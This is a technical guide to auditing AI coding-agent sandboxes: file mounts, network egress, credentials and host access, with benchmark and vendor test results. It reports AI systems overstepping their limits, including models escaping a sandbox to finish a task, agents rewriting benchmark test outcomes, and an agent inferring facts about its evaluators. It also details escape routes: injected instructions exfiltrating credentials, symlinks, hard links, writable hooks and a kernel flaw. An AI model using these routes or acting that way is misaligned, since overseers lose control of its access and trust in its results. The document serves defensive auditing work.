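# Escape audits of AI sandboxes: checking mounts, network egress, credentials and host access

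## What an escape audit checks and how an AI sandbox is built

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read and write files and run commands on a computer. Developers use these agents to fix bugs, run tests and install software libraries, often without watching each step. An AI sandbox is the restricted environment where the agent's code and tool calls run. The host is the machine the sandbox runs on, including its operating system and services. An escape audit is a recurring check that compares the access the agent is supposed to have with the access it actually has.

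Suppose a developer gives a coding agent one project folder and one package service, a server from which programs download libraries. Without a sandbox, the agent can also reach more or less whatever the developer can, such as other folders, keys to cloud accounts and machines on the office network. With a sandbox it can reach less, but often more than people expect. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an optional sandbox that restricts where shell commands can write. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, those commands can by default read the entire computer except certain denied directories, and the usual locations of Amazon cloud credentials and SSH keys are among the places they can read. This was still the default in October 2026. The package service extends the agent's reach further, because installing a package can run code before the agent's own command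 runs. AI Engineer's *sandboxes and execution isolation* makes this point about a program that only summarises a table.

An escape occurs when the agent reaches files, networks, credentials or host resources outside the intended limits, whether through a software flaw or a path left open. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes two of the company's most instructive incidents as cases where data left through a route that the rules permitted.

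### The parts, in the order an auditor meets them

Process isolation comes first. An operating system can start a process (a running program) with a reduced view of the machine. On Linux, a tool called bubblewrap does this, and on macOS, the built-in Seatbelt framework does. The limits also apply to any processes the program starts. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes the goal as a restricted view of the files, bounded network access, controlled environment variables (named values that a program inherits when it starts) and no credentials without an explicit grant. The paper adds that sandboxing is effective only if it mediates all relevant effects.

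According to Anthropic's October 2026 documentation, Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's built-in file tools run outside it under separate permission rules, so a setting that stops a shell command from reading a file does not stop the built-in reading tool. Hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments) and local MCP servers (helper programs that connect the agent to other software) also run outside the sandbox, with the user's full access. An auditor therefore starts by listing which processes run inside the sandbox. If too few do, the fix is to run the whole agent inside a container, a virtual machine or a standalone sandbox program.

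A container gives a group of processes its own filesystem, process list and network stack, but it shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system that handles every request for files, memory or network access. *Tracekit Box* (2026) notes that a kernel bug in one container is therefore a bug in all of them. A virtual machine runs its own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel does not directly compromise the host. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* notes that virtual machines are not automatically safer, since much depends on the hypervisor, the software that runs them. Sandbox engines differ in strength, speed and setup effort, but all have openings that their owners made on purpose.

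One such opening is a mount, a host directory or volume that is visible inside the sandbox. The project folder in the example reaches the agent this way. Docker, best known for its container software, also sells a product that runs each agent in a small virtual machine, where the agent has full administrator rights. The virtual machine's boundary protects the host, as does keeping the list of shared items short. Docker notes that when the user shares a folder directly, the agent edits the same files that the user sees on the host. A read-only mount prevents these edits but can still expose secrets, because project folders often contain passwords, tokens or private keys.

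Egress is network traffic that leaves the sandbox, including the lookups that turn a name such as example.com into a numerical address. In a common design, the sandbox has no direct route to the network. Its traffic goes to a proxy, an intermediary on the host, which checks each destination against an allowlist of permitted destinations and refuses any that is not listed. In the example, the only entry is the package service. By default, Claude Code's proxy checks the requested hostname and does not decrypt the traffic, so it restricts where data goes without inspecting the contents. Anthropic's deployment guide warns that an agent can send data to any domain on the list. Transitive reachability is the separate question of whether the listed service can itself reach other destinations.

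Credentials are the passwords, tokens and keys that let a program act on someone's behalf. The simplest arrangement is to put them in the sandbox, but any code there can then read and copy them. With credential injection, a proxy outside the sandbox adds the secret to a request, so the agent can use it without seeing it. In *Tracekit Box*, the virtual machine holds only a placeholder. The host proxy replaces it with the real value in one header, only for requests to exactly specified hosts, and removes that value from the responses. The agent can still do whatever the credential permits at those hosts, so an auditor checks the credential's permissions as well as its location.

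The last part is the supervising program, or harness, which passes the model's requests to the tools. According to the review *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), the harness must determine how much of the environment to expose. It may also be able to make exceptions to the sandbox. In Claude Code, a privileged process outside the sandbox determines whether to enforce it for each command. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected instruction, or a tired user approving a request, can cause that process to run a command unsandboxed. The setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands: false` prevents blocked commands from being retried outside the sandbox. An auditor checks for this setting and for any list of commands that the configuration exempts.

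### Three causes, and why a rule in a prompt is not a boundary

An agent can reach things it should not because of prompt injection, model error or an outside attack. In prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material the agent processes, such as a web page or the README file of a code repository, and the model follows them. Model error can happen without an attacker. For example, Anthropic reports that its models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to finish a task. An outside attack targets the software around the model, such as the proxy or the program that launches the tools.

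Anthropic categorizes these risks a little differently, counting prompt injection as outside attack and treating misuse by the user as a separate category. An internal exercise in February 2026 shows why the user matters. A researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup instructions, but one step sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude completed the transfer in 24 of 25 repetitions. Because the instruction came from the legitimate user, defences that look for a departure from the user's intent could not detect the attack. Blocking the outgoing request or access to the credentials file would have stopped the transfer, whatever the source of the instruction.

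Instructions to stay in the project folder and contact only the package service are worth having, but they change what the model tends to do without limiting what it can do. The same is true of training and of classifiers that screen the model's actions. Anthropic reports that on a prompt injection benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, one of its stronger models, succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and around 5–6% after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. The second figure is more relevant for an agent that reads untrusted text all day, since an attacker can usually try again.

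People asked to approve each action may do so without checking carefully. Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of the permission prompts they saw. An operating-system limit does not depend on the model's judgement or the user's attention, because it applies to the running process whatever command the model issues.

Even with these measures, the boundary can still fail. In Anthropic's experience, the mature components (hypervisors, system-call filters) held, while a proxy it had written itself failed. That is a reason to use environmental limits and to check them, especially the parts a team built in-house.

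### Four questions and two ways to answer them

An escape audit checks which files the agent can read or change, which network destinations it can contact, which credentials it can see or use, and which host resources it can access. Anthropic's deployment guide groups its advice on least privilege (giving a program only the access its task needs) into nearly the same categories: filesystem, network, credentials and system capabilities. A shorter checklist in Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* covers what is writable through a mount, which credentials are reachable, and what the egress policy allows.

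The answers affect one another. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* explains that an agent with open network access could send out SSH keys it finds on disk, while one with open file access could tamper with system resources to gain network access. Some items also belong under a different question than they first appear to. For example, the Docker service's control socket appears as a file in a directory listing, but access to it amounts to access to the host.

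An auditor can answer each question by reading the declared configuration from outside, in settings files, launch options and proxy rules. The auditor can also test the effective limits from inside, by having the agent's own tools attempt an action and observing the result.

| Question | Declared configuration, read from outside | Effective limits, tested from inside |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Mount list; read and write rules | Try to read and write a harmless marker file outside the project folder |
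| Network | Proxy allowlist; firewall rules | Try a destination that is not on the list, then the package service |
| Credentials | Injection rules; permissions of each token | Check that known variables and credential files are absent or hold only placeholders |
| Host | Privileges; sockets; tools that run outside the sandbox | Check that host processes and control sockets are out of reach |

Reading the configuration is the only practical way to get a full list of what a sandbox can reach. Nobody can test every path on a disk or every address on the internet, and a handful of probes will miss a forgotten mount with an odd name. Testing catches problems the configuration doesn't show, including software that ignores a setting or never loads it.

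A test from inside the sandbox has to run where the agent's commands run. In Claude Code, commands that a person types at the shell prompt usually run outside the sandbox, so Anthropic tells users to have Claude run the check and to decline any offer to retry a failed command outside the sandbox.

Most of these tests are negative tests, which harmlessly attempt something forbidden and pass if the sandbox blocks it. A negative test also needs a positive control, a permitted action that shows the test itself works. A start-up script for Anthropic's example container, as shown on the code-analysis site CodeFactor, includes both. After setting the firewall rules, the script tries to reach example.com and stops with an error if it succeeds. It then tries to reach GitHub's API, which the rules allow, and reports an error if it fails. Without the GitHub check, a container with a broken network would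 pass.

The pair still covers only web traffic. In 2025, Anthropic's *Development containers* listed outbound name lookups and SSH connections as permitted for the same container. An auditor who cares about those has to test them separately, because a refused web page is not evidence about either.

The results also need more categories than pass and fail. *Verification checks*, the documentation of one developer's sandbox project, uses three. "Blocked" means the attempt failed in the way the sandbox should make it fail. "Escaped" means it succeeded despite being forbidden, and one such result fails the whole run. "Inconclusive" means it produced no error but did not demonstrate a breach either. Inconclusive results should not be counted as passes, and the tool suggests a follow-up for them.

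The cloud-security consultancy ControlPlane makes *sandbox-probe*, a tool that runs inside a sandbox and lists what it can reach from there. ControlPlane states that the tool does not guard against an agent that intercepts and rewrites its output, so the auditor should confirm results from the host where possible, by looking for the marker file on the disk or the attempted connection in the proxy's log.

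### A small case of disagreement

Claude Code's sandbox can be enabled in the settings file but fail to run. On Linux it depends on bubblewrap, and if that package is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without sandboxing. An auditor who checks only for `sandbox.enabled: true` in the settings file will miss this. A negative test detects it by having the agent try to create an empty file in the home directory, outside every location it may write to. If the file appears, the developer installs bubblewrap and sets `failIfUnavailable` to true, which makes Claude Code exit at startup when the sandbox cannot run. The auditor then deletes the file and repeats the test, which passes if the sandbox blocks that write but allows one inside the project folder.

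A configuration error can also make a sandbox stricter than intended. Anthropic's standalone sandbox program starts even if its default settings file is missing, and it then blocks all network access. Every negative network test would pass, and only the failure of the positive control, the connection to the package service, would show that the developer's rules were never in force. Anthropic advises, "Don't take a clean start as proof your settings loaded."

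In Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, an administrator can create a network policy, but according to Kubernetes' *Network Policies*, it has no effect without a controller that implements it. Documentation can also be unreliable. The main text of Docker's page on sandbox isolation describes a shared store of agent skills as read-only by default, but the page's diagram labels it read-write. An auditor can check which is true of a given sandbox by attempting a harmless write. According to the same page, existing sandboxes keep their mounts until someone recreates them, so if a team tightens its approved configuration, older sandboxes keep running with the looser one. Drift is any change that makes a running sandbox differ from its approved configuration, and it is the main reason to repeat an audit.

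### What the name covers

"Escape audit" is a descriptive name for a practice that has no standard procedure, fixed scope or certificate, so two teams that use the phrase may check different things. It differs from some better-established practices.

An evaluation of the model measures its behaviour, such as how often it follows an injected instruction or attempts something it should not. An escape audit measures what would happen if the model did these things. A well-behaved model could do well in such an evaluation even if its sandbox had no working limits.

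Continuous monitoring checks live activity and raises an alarm, so it can catch problems between audits, but only those the monitor can detect. Anthropic's corporate customers found that the virtual machine containing one of its agents also prevented their endpoint security software from inspecting what happened inside. And when injected text leads an agent to send data out through a permitted service, the log shows an ordinary authorised call.

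An escape audit is most similar to a penetration test, in which specialists attack a system to find unknown weaknesses, chain them together and try to show how much damage would follow. An escape audit makes harmless attempts to exceed documented limits, so a team can run it often, but it will miss the inventive attack that a good tester might find. Both methods can reveal that basic limits are missing. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) reports that both tested systems let agents execute arbitrary code with excessive privileges, unrestricted file access and outbound network connections. An audit of the four questions should have found all of these problems without an attack.

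## Testing the sandbox itself: SandboxEval and Red Hat's three-way comparison

Researchers who measure how well language models write code usually have to run that code, and some of it may be harmful. *SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) provides 51 tests for the environments where that code runs. Each test is a short Python program that attempts something malicious code might attempt, and a team runs it where the model's code would run. The tests don't involve a model, so the results describe only the environment.

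They tried the suite on Dyff, their institute's open-source platform for assessing AI systems. Dyff runs untrusted code in a separate container, under an ordinary user account, with limits on time and resources. A Kubernetes network policy blocks all traffic except to a few internal addresses that Kubernetes needs. The container also runs on gVisor, software that handles most kernel requests itself instead of passing them to the host.

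| What the test code attempts | Tests | Result on Dyff |
|---|---|---|
| Learn about the system, such as its processor, network, users and environment variables | 10 | Mostly successful; no access to sensors, other users or their processes |
| Explore folders | 6 | Successful |
| Read file ownership, permissions and other attributes | 3 | Successful |
| Change files, their contents or their ownership | 17 | Write access only in `/tmp` and `/proc`; no change of ownership or permissions |
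| Communicate with the outside, including web requests, name lookups, SSH and email | 8 | No success |
| Exhaust resources, gain administrator rights, damage files or shut the system down | 7 | No success |

A success in this table can be harmless. Programs need to know the time zone, and most of what the code could see belonged to its own container. The environment variables did need attention because they included keys, internet addresses and hashes. Dyff's developers then reviewed whether the container needed those variables. In an audit, the result is safe if every variable has a reason to be there. The fix is to remove any that don't from the launch configuration and replace any working key that the code could read.

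Rabin and colleagues recorded "Denied" both when a test hit a permission error and when it didn't return the expected outcome, so a badly written test could be mistaken for a working restriction. They also ran the communication tests directly on an ordinary research laptop, where all of them succeeded, as did attempts to restart or shut down the machine. The laptop was in effect a positive control for those tests, and the team's best protection against this mistake.

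Some of the other results are indirect. To avoid damage, the team checked whether the code had permission to change a file without actually changing it. It also used substitutes for dangerous operations, such as treating the ability to write random data in many folders as a sign that code could fill the disk. Rabin and colleagues acknowledge that these substitutes indicate risk but do not show what the real action would do.

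### What has followed since 2025

The Dyff results are now dated, and they cover one Linux installation in early 2025, with tests in one programming language. Later work has also made one of the milder findings look more important. Rabin and colleagues thought the system information visible on Dyff gave code little help in escaping to the host. They may well be right, but an agent can use that information in other ways.

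The UK AI Security Institute's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment in which researchers put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox and asked it to find out how and why they had deployed it. At first, the only things it could reach outside the sandbox were language models, through internal proxies. It identified the institute from domain names in network settings and certificates, and inferred an employee's full name from a username in the container's name-lookup settings. A single request returned more than a thousand names of fine-tuned models, which the agent used to work out a timeline of the institute's research. The researchers tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to recover the same information.

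This matters for evaluations because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. It also matters for confidentiality, because an agent that can contact outside services may include what it has learned in a request. An auditor should therefore consider what an agent could infer from all the visible details together. Neutral usernames and a shorter list of models would remove some of the clues AISI found, though the institute warns that a very empty environment can also suggest a test.

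Other developers have turned one-off tests into a condition for starting work. *Parallax* (2026) describes a system in which the agent process tries four forbidden actions at every launch, before any call to the model: writing to the host's filesystem, reading a known host file, contacting an unauthorised address and accessing the program that supervises it. If any attempt succeeds, the system does not start. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) also required every check to pass before its experiment could begin, including a check that a planted marker stayed hidden. Such checks catch configuration drift that an annual audit would miss for months.

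It also helps to state which limits are unproven. *RecreationWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, has firewall rules that let the agent's account reach only the local machine and the model's address. For its Android version, however, the documentation states that the measures reduce exposure but do not establish hard network isolation. That statement gives auditors a specific gap to check, which the word "sandboxed" alone would have hidden.

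### One harmless test from start to finish

OpenShell, an open-source program from NVIDIA, restricts what an agent can do and sends its network traffic through a proxy. The proxy can distinguish between reading from a web service (a GET request) and submitting something to it (a POST request). NVIDIA's *Write Your First Sandbox Network Policy* includes a test of this distinction that needs no account or secret. The policy in the test lets the command-line program `curl` read from GitHub's API but not write to it.

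The permitted action is a GET request to a GitHub address that returns a random aphorism. If the aphorism arrives, the network works and the rule is in force. The forbidden action is a POST request that would open an issue titled "oops" in a demonstration repository. The expected response is a 403 with the error `policy_denied` and the policy name, `github_api`.

GitHub rejects new issues from anonymous callers, so the POST would do no harm even if the sandbox let it through. For the same reason, a refusal alone is no evidence that the sandbox works. The auditor has to check the error text to establish that the proxy, rather than GitHub, refused the request.

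OpenShell records the result as a line in its log, which the auditor reads from the host. The line contains the time, the word DENIED, the method, the full address and the policy that blocked the request. The auditor can then write a short entry: GET succeeded, POST refused by `github_api`, log entry matches, pass. Deleting the sandbox afterwards stops its processes and removes any credentials it held.

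If the POST gets through, the first thing to check is the rule's enforcement setting. With `audit`, OpenShell logs violations without blocking them, so the fix is to change the setting to `enforce` and rerun both requests. If the log looks empty, the search may be limited to warnings, which excludes these events because NVIDIA classifies them as informational.

The pair can also use the same action with different senders. In Kubernetes' *Declare Network Policy*, a request to a web server times out when it comes from a pod (one or more containers that Kubernetes runs as a unit) without the required label. The same request from a pod with the label succeeds and serves as the positive control.

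### Three pods, two attacks

Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers and found that researchers almost never use a shared benchmark to compare designs that isolate an agent with designs that limit its permissions. Red Hat (2026), whose OpenShift platform runs containers for companies, published a small comparison along these lines in July 2026. It set up three pods with the same coding agent, container image and model.

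One pod ran in a lightweight virtual machine, using Red Hat's version of the open-source Kata Containers, with no policy on outgoing traffic. The second ran under OpenShell in an ordinary container, with a policy that allowed outgoing traffic only to the model's server. The third ran OpenShell inside a Kata virtual machine.

In the first attack, Red Hat tried to send the pod's environment variables to a listener it had placed in the same cluster. Microsoft researchers had shown in June that instructions hidden in a GitHub pull request could make agents leak secrets this way. Red Hat prepared a file with such instructions but ran the sending command directly rather than through a model, assuming that models will sometimes follow them.

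The second attack used CVE-2026-31431, a known flaw in the Linux kernel that lets an unprivileged program alter the cached copy of a file it only has permission to read. Red Hat targeted a harmless marker file, then started a fresh pod from the same image on the same machine and read the marker there to see whether the change had spread to another container.

| Protection | Sending data to the listener | Altering the marker file |
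|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine only | The listener received the data | The file stayed intact |
| OpenShell only | The proxy refused and the listener received nothing | The change appeared in the fresh pod |
| Both | The proxy refused and the listener received nothing | The file stayed intact |

One strength of the design is that each attack succeeded against one pod, so a broken test can't explain why it was blocked on the others. Another is that the listener and the fresh pod provided evidence from outside the pod under attack. Red Hat attributes the different results to where each layer works. A virtual machine treats an outgoing web request as normal traffic, while OpenShell's limits depend on the kernel working correctly.

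The comparison is still a vendor's test of its own products. Red Hat sells the virtual machine layer, backs OpenShell and includes OpenShell as a preview in its AI platform. It also chose one attack for each layer and had argued in advance that the layer would stop it, so the combined pod was almost certain to stop both. Red Hat did publish the configurations and scripts, so an outsider can repeat the work or add attacks that neither layer is well suited to stop.

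Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-002 Cryptographic Subsystem Privilege Escalation* (2026) dates the company's first fix for the kernel flaw to 4 May, more than two months before the comparison appeared. The pods ran on OpenShift 4.21, and Red Hat lists 4.21.14 as the release in that line with the repaired kernel, so the machine must have been running an older release. A team that has installed the update should not see the same failure, but the test still shows how a shared kernel would fare against the next flaw of this sort.

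Red Hat labels the OpenShell-only result "HOST COMPROMISED", which overstates what it measured. The attack changed a file that another container could see, which is a serious breach, but the test did not take control of the host. On the virtual machine, the attack failed because the file-sharing system gave it nothing to act on. Red Hat argues that the hardware boundary would also contain an attacker who had corrupted the virtual machine's own kernel. That is plausible, but the test did not cover that case.

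Still, the result from the OpenShell-only pod casts doubt on Red Hat's claim, in its announcement of the preview, that a manipulated agent can bypass controls at the application layer but not those at the kernel layer. The second attack succeeded in that pod even though OpenShell's kernel-enforced limits on files and system calls were all active.

The result is also specific to one version of OpenShell. In July, OpenShell's proxy and supervisor shared a kernel with the agent. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenShell deploying the supervisor and the agent's sandbox separately, for example in two containers. Two ordinary containers on one machine still share the host's kernel, so this change alone may not help against a kernel flaw, and a team would have to rerun the test to find out.

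### What a pass covers

OpenShell passed the first attack by refusing one web request to one unlisted address. The attack did not include name lookups or sending data to the model's server, which the policy allowed. Red Hat does not report how many times it repeated the tests or whether the agent could still finish a coding task in each pod. SandboxEval's 51 tests cover far more paths, but Rabin and colleagues do not claim to cover every malicious action.

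According to *AI Sandboxes* (2026), isolation mechanisms can establish a claim about isolation, but other assurances need further evidence. Even the isolation claim holds only for the configuration and software version tested. Red Hat reports that the kernel flaw had been in Linux for nine years before anyone found it. During those years, a machine open to this attack could have passed every known test in an audit.

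### Why the test environment should be harder to defeat than the target

These limits matter most when the agent's assigned task is to find security flaws. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, argue that the environment for such an evaluation must be more secure than the target inside it. Suppose an evaluator asks an agent to find a subtle flaw in a well-vetted cryptographic library, and runs the test in a container on an average Linux system with the answers stored on the host. The agent can earn a high score by analysing the library or by escaping the container and reading the answers, which may be easier. If it escapes, the evaluator has a security breach and a score that doesn't measure the agent's ability to find the flaw.

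Abdelnabi and colleagues distinguish inner protections, such as training a model not to cheat, from outer protections, which limit its environment. They think the evaluation should not rely on inner protections, because it measures the very skill that an escape requires. As evidence that models may cheat, they cite an audit in which agents exploited weaknesses in well-known coding benchmarks, for example by rewriting test outcomes, and reached success rates of 100%.

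AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* advises stronger sandboxes as models become more capable and the stakes of an evaluation rise, and offers virtual machines for high-risk work. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reports that advanced models, when asked to, could often get out of containers with common configuration mistakes. Because the models were trying to escape the containers, AISI placed each container inside a hardened virtual machine.

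The rule is harder to apply when nobody knows how secure either side is. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest giving an agent a budget, say $10,000, to defeat the environment, and treating the environment as effectively secure if the agent fails. They admit that this is no guarantee, and the figure will become outdated as models get better and cheaper. They also recommend canaries, which are random values hidden where an honest agent has no reason to look. If one appears in the agent's answer, the evaluator discards the score. A canary can't stop an escape, and it doesn't detect an agent that reads the value without repeating it.

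Abdollahi and colleagues built a prototype that assumes the agent may take over its whole virtual machine. They put the supervisor, credentials and logs in a second virtual machine, and the hardware isolates the two machines from each other and from the host. All of the agent's file and network requests must pass through the second machine. They measured data throughput between the two machines as 51–70% lower than between processes in a single virtual machine. An agent can still misuse a remote service that the policy allows it to contact.

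## Filesystem mounts: the shared folders of Claude Cowork and Docker Sandboxes

An isolated agent still needs some of its user's files, and a virtual machine does not protect a folder mounted inside it. The damage the agent can do there depends on which folder the user shares and in which mode.

Claude Cowork and Docker Sandboxes give users different choices. Cowork is Anthropic's agent for general office work, and many of its users don't write code. Docker Sandboxes is Docker's virtual-machine product for coding agents.

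### What Cowork exposes

A Cowork user connects a folder, and the agent works inside it in one of three modes. Read-only mode lets the agent read files but not change them. Read-write mode also lets it create, edit and delete them. Read-write-no-delete mode blocks deletion but allows edits, so the agent can still destroy a spreadsheet's contents by overwriting it with a blank one. Users therefore still need backups, which Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* recommends along with a dedicated working folder.

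By default, Cowork also asks the user before permanently deleting files. This protection doesn't cover computer use, a feature that lets Claude click and type in the user's own applications. Claude can use those applications to open, change or delete files outside the connected folders. An auditor should therefore check whether computer use is on, as well as which folders are connected.

By October 2026, Cowork was running tasks on Anthropic's servers by default. These sessions reach the user's folders through the desktop app, which must be open. Any file Claude opens this way is sent to Anthropic's servers for processing, so a read-only mode prevents changes to the file but doesn't stop its contents from leaving the computer.

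Some existing desktop installations still run tasks locally, where the agent can reach the same folder in two ways. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, Claude's file tools run directly on the user's computer under the app's permission rules, while shell commands run in a virtual machine. Anthropic says that in an edition of the app it calls "third-party", the file tools on Windows can work in a folder attached from a USB stick, but the virtual machine never mounts it. An audit that used only shell commands would therefore miss the agent's access to that folder.

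The `allowedWorkspaceFolders` setting lets administrators restrict which folders users can connect. Anthropic leaves it unrestricted by default. In the third-party edition, each entry can also have a mode, so a company could let staff edit `~/Documents/Claude` but only read a shared reference folder. Anthropic warns against listing the home folder, which holds SSH keys and shell startup files, because Claude can read every listed folder in any mode. Marking the home folder read-only prevents changes in Cowork, but not in the app's coding sessions.

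Cowork may mount more than the connected folders. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that in July 2026, researchers at Accomplish AI showed that code in Cowork's local virtual machine could reach files across a Mac, because the machine had a writable share of the host's disk that only its administrator account was meant to use. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description that the virtual machine could access only the workspace and the `.claude` folder.

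The Next Web adds that Anthropic closed the report without a direct fix, and that the next version ran in the cloud by default. Anyone who still runs Cowork locally should check what the virtual machine shares, as well as the folders shown in the app. If it shares the whole disk, the user can fix this by restricting that share or moving the work to the cloud.

### What Docker Sandboxes exposes

Docker's *Isolation layers* describes three ways to give an agent a project, including a mountless sandbox and a direct mount. In a mountless sandbox, the agent gets no project folder from the host and keeps its work inside the virtual machine until the user deletes it. With a direct mount, the agent can read, change and delete anything in the shared folder, and its changes appear on the host immediately.

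Clone mode is for projects that use Git, a program that records changes to files. Docker mounts the host's repository (the project folder with its history) read-only, and the agent works on a private copy inside the virtual machine. The agent cannot change the original but can read all of it, including any secrets in files that Git ignores. Docker states that credentials and settings in the repository's `.git/config` file stay on the host. But the read-only mount covers the whole repository, so an auditor should test this claim by trying to read that file in the mount at `/run/sandbox/source`.

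If a developer names no folder, `sbx create` makes a sandbox with no mounts, while `sbx run` mounts the current directory with full write access. According to Docker's *Default security posture*, this access includes hidden files and build scripts. A developer who types `sbx run claude` in the home folder therefore shares that folder with the sandbox, unless a company policy forbids it.

Docker also shares a store of skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for particular kinds of work. The user can set each sandbox's access to the store to `off`, `readonly` or `readwrite` when creating it. Docker's *Share agent skills* warns that an agent with write access can alter skills that other sandboxes load, including those with read-only access. Unless a sandbox is set to `off`, an auditor judging its exposure therefore needs to know which other sandboxes can write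 to the store.

Companies can limit which host folders developers mount. Without a company policy, developers can mount any path, according to Docker's *Organization filesystem access policies*. Docker checks the policy when someone creates or starts a sandbox, so a running sandbox keeps its old mount until it stops. Restarting a sandbox applies a new folder rule, but changing the skills setting or clone mode requires a new sandbox.

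### The mount check, step by step

1. List the mounts from the host. For Cowork, record the connected folders, the administrator's folder setting and, for local sessions, the folders that the virtual machine shares. For Docker Sandboxes, record the folder and options used to create each sandbox, then run `sbx policy ls --wide` to see the rules in force. Rules whose names begin with `default-fs-` mean that developers can mount any path.

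2. List the mounts again from inside, where the agent's shell commands run. On Linux, the command `findmnt` prints each mount with its source and options. Some entries will be ordinary parts of the operating system. For Cowork's local virtual machine, Anthropic describes the rest as the attached folders, a scratch area, and read-only material such as skills and plugins. Investigate any host folder that appears in only one of the two lists. An ordinary account inside the sandbox may not see everything that an administrator account can reach.

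3. Match each mount to a stated need. If nobody can say why a mount exists, remove it. If the agent only needs to consult a folder, make the mount read-only, and if it needs one subfolder, share only that subfolder.

4. Test reading, writing and deleting with harmless marker files. On the host, put one marker in the shared folder and another in a neighbouring folder that the agent should not see. Ask the agent to read both, then to edit and delete the first and create a new file beside it. Check the results on the host, because a write that succeeds inside may have changed only a private copy. In clone mode, the agent should be able to edit its own copy but not the files at `/run/sandbox/source`. Repeat the test with the agent's built-in file tools if they run outside the sandbox. If the app asks for permission, record "asked" rather than "blocked", since a user could say yes.

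5. Test links in the shared folder, as described below.

6. Look for sockets, home directories and caches. A socket is a file through which programs talk to each other, and `find` with the option `-type s` lists the sockets in a folder. The container engine's control socket should never be there. A shared package cache also deserves attention because other projects may install software from it.

### Links that lead out of the folder

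A symbolic link is a file that points to another path. If a program checks only that a link is in an approved folder before following it, an agent could use the link to reach files outside that folder. Anthropic advises developers to resolve the link first and then check its destination, and it enforces the folder allowlist in its third-party edition this way. Docker Sandboxes does not follow links that point outside the workspace.

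To test this, the auditor puts two links in the shared folder, one to a marker inside it and one to a marker outside. The agent should be able to open only the first. In a virtual machine, the second may fail because its destination doesn't exist there, so the auditor learns little about the order of the checks. The test is more informative with Cowork's local file tools, because they run on the host, where the destination exists. If the second link opens, the user should disconnect the folder and report the problem to the vendor, since changing the folder's mode won't correct the order of the checks.

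Hard links need a different check because a hard link is a second name for the same file, with no destination to resolve. Docker warns that if a file in a direct mount is hard-linked to a file elsewhere on the host, the agent can read and change that file through the shared folder. Company folder policies do not prevent this. On macOS or Linux, running `find . -type f -links +1` in the shared folder lists every file with more than one name. Some package managers create hard links to save disk space, so a result isn't necessarily a problem. If a link does expose a file the agent shouldn't reach, the developer can replace it with a separate copy. Clone mode would prevent changes to the linked file, but the agent could still read it.

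### Files that host programs run later

An agent can stay within its folder and still cause code to run on the host. Many development tools read configuration from the project folder and run the commands they find there. Git runs hooks when a developer commits or pushes changes. Code editors can start tasks when someone opens a project, and build tools run scripts when someone compiles it. If an agent changes one of these files, the developer's software may later run the agent's commands with the developer's full access.

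Similarly, between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of project files that took effect in Claude Code before the user had agreed to trust the folder. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded a repository whose settings file defined a hook, and Claude Code ran the hook at startup, before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. Claude Code now reads such files only after the user agrees. The files in these reports came from outside attackers, but an agent with write access can leave the same kind of file in a folder that the developer already trusts.

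Instructions can persist in the same way, because Claude reloads instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md` at the start of each session. Text that an attacker gets into one could influence later sessions. Docker keeps a user's personal agent settings out of the sandbox, but the project's settings remain available there.

The best protection is to make these files read-only inside the sandbox, as Docker does for some of its own files. Docker's environment files set up a sandbox and can include commands that run on the host. Its *Sandbox environment files* advises keeping them outside any folder the agent can write to. If one has to be in the project, it should be at the top level, where Docker mounts it read-only by default. Docker's *Sandbox Mode* describes a setup in which the agent can write to its working directory but not to its configuration directory. An auditor can test such protection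 by having the agent add a harmless comment to a protected file and then to an ordinary source file. Only the second edit should succeed.

Where the files have to stay writable, someone needs to review them before using the project on the host. Docker recommends treating them like a contribution from an untrusted stranger. Its list includes:

- Git hooks
- build files such as `Makefile` and `package.json`
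- editor tasks in `.vscode` and `.idea`
- the settings of AI tools, in `.claude` and `.codex`
- the configuration of continuous integration (CI), the automated jobs that run when someone pushes code to a shared repository

`git diff` shows changes to a project but leaves out hooks, so Docker tells users to list `.git/hooks/` separately. The review should also cover `.git/config`, because it can make ordinary Git commands start other programs. It is safest to read that file in a plain text viewer before running Git.

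A team can make this easier by recording a checksum of each file before the session. A checksum is a short value that changes when the file does. The team should keep the record outside the shared folder and compare it with new checksums after the session. The result is safe if nothing has changed or if a person has read and approved every change. Otherwise, the developer restores the files from a clean copy. To test the review, an auditor can add a harmless comment to a build file and see whether the reviewer notices.

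### An example mount table

Suppose a developer uses Docker Sandboxes to fix bugs in an online shop. The approved configuration includes the shop's code, a folder of documentation and read-only access to the team's skills. The mount check might produce this table:

| Source on the host | Mode found | Purpose | Result | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `~/work/shop` | Direct, read-write | Edit the code | Edits work, but the agent can also change Git hooks | Recreate the sandbox in clone mode |
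| `~/work/api-docs` | Read-only | Consult documentation | Reading works; writing and deleting fail | None |
| Shared skills store | `readwrite` | Use the team's skills | The agent's marker appears in the store on the host | Review the skills; recreate the sandbox with `readonly` |
| `~/.npm`, a package cache | Read-write | Install packages faster | The marker appears in a cache that other projects use | Remove the mount; keep a separate cache in the sandbox |
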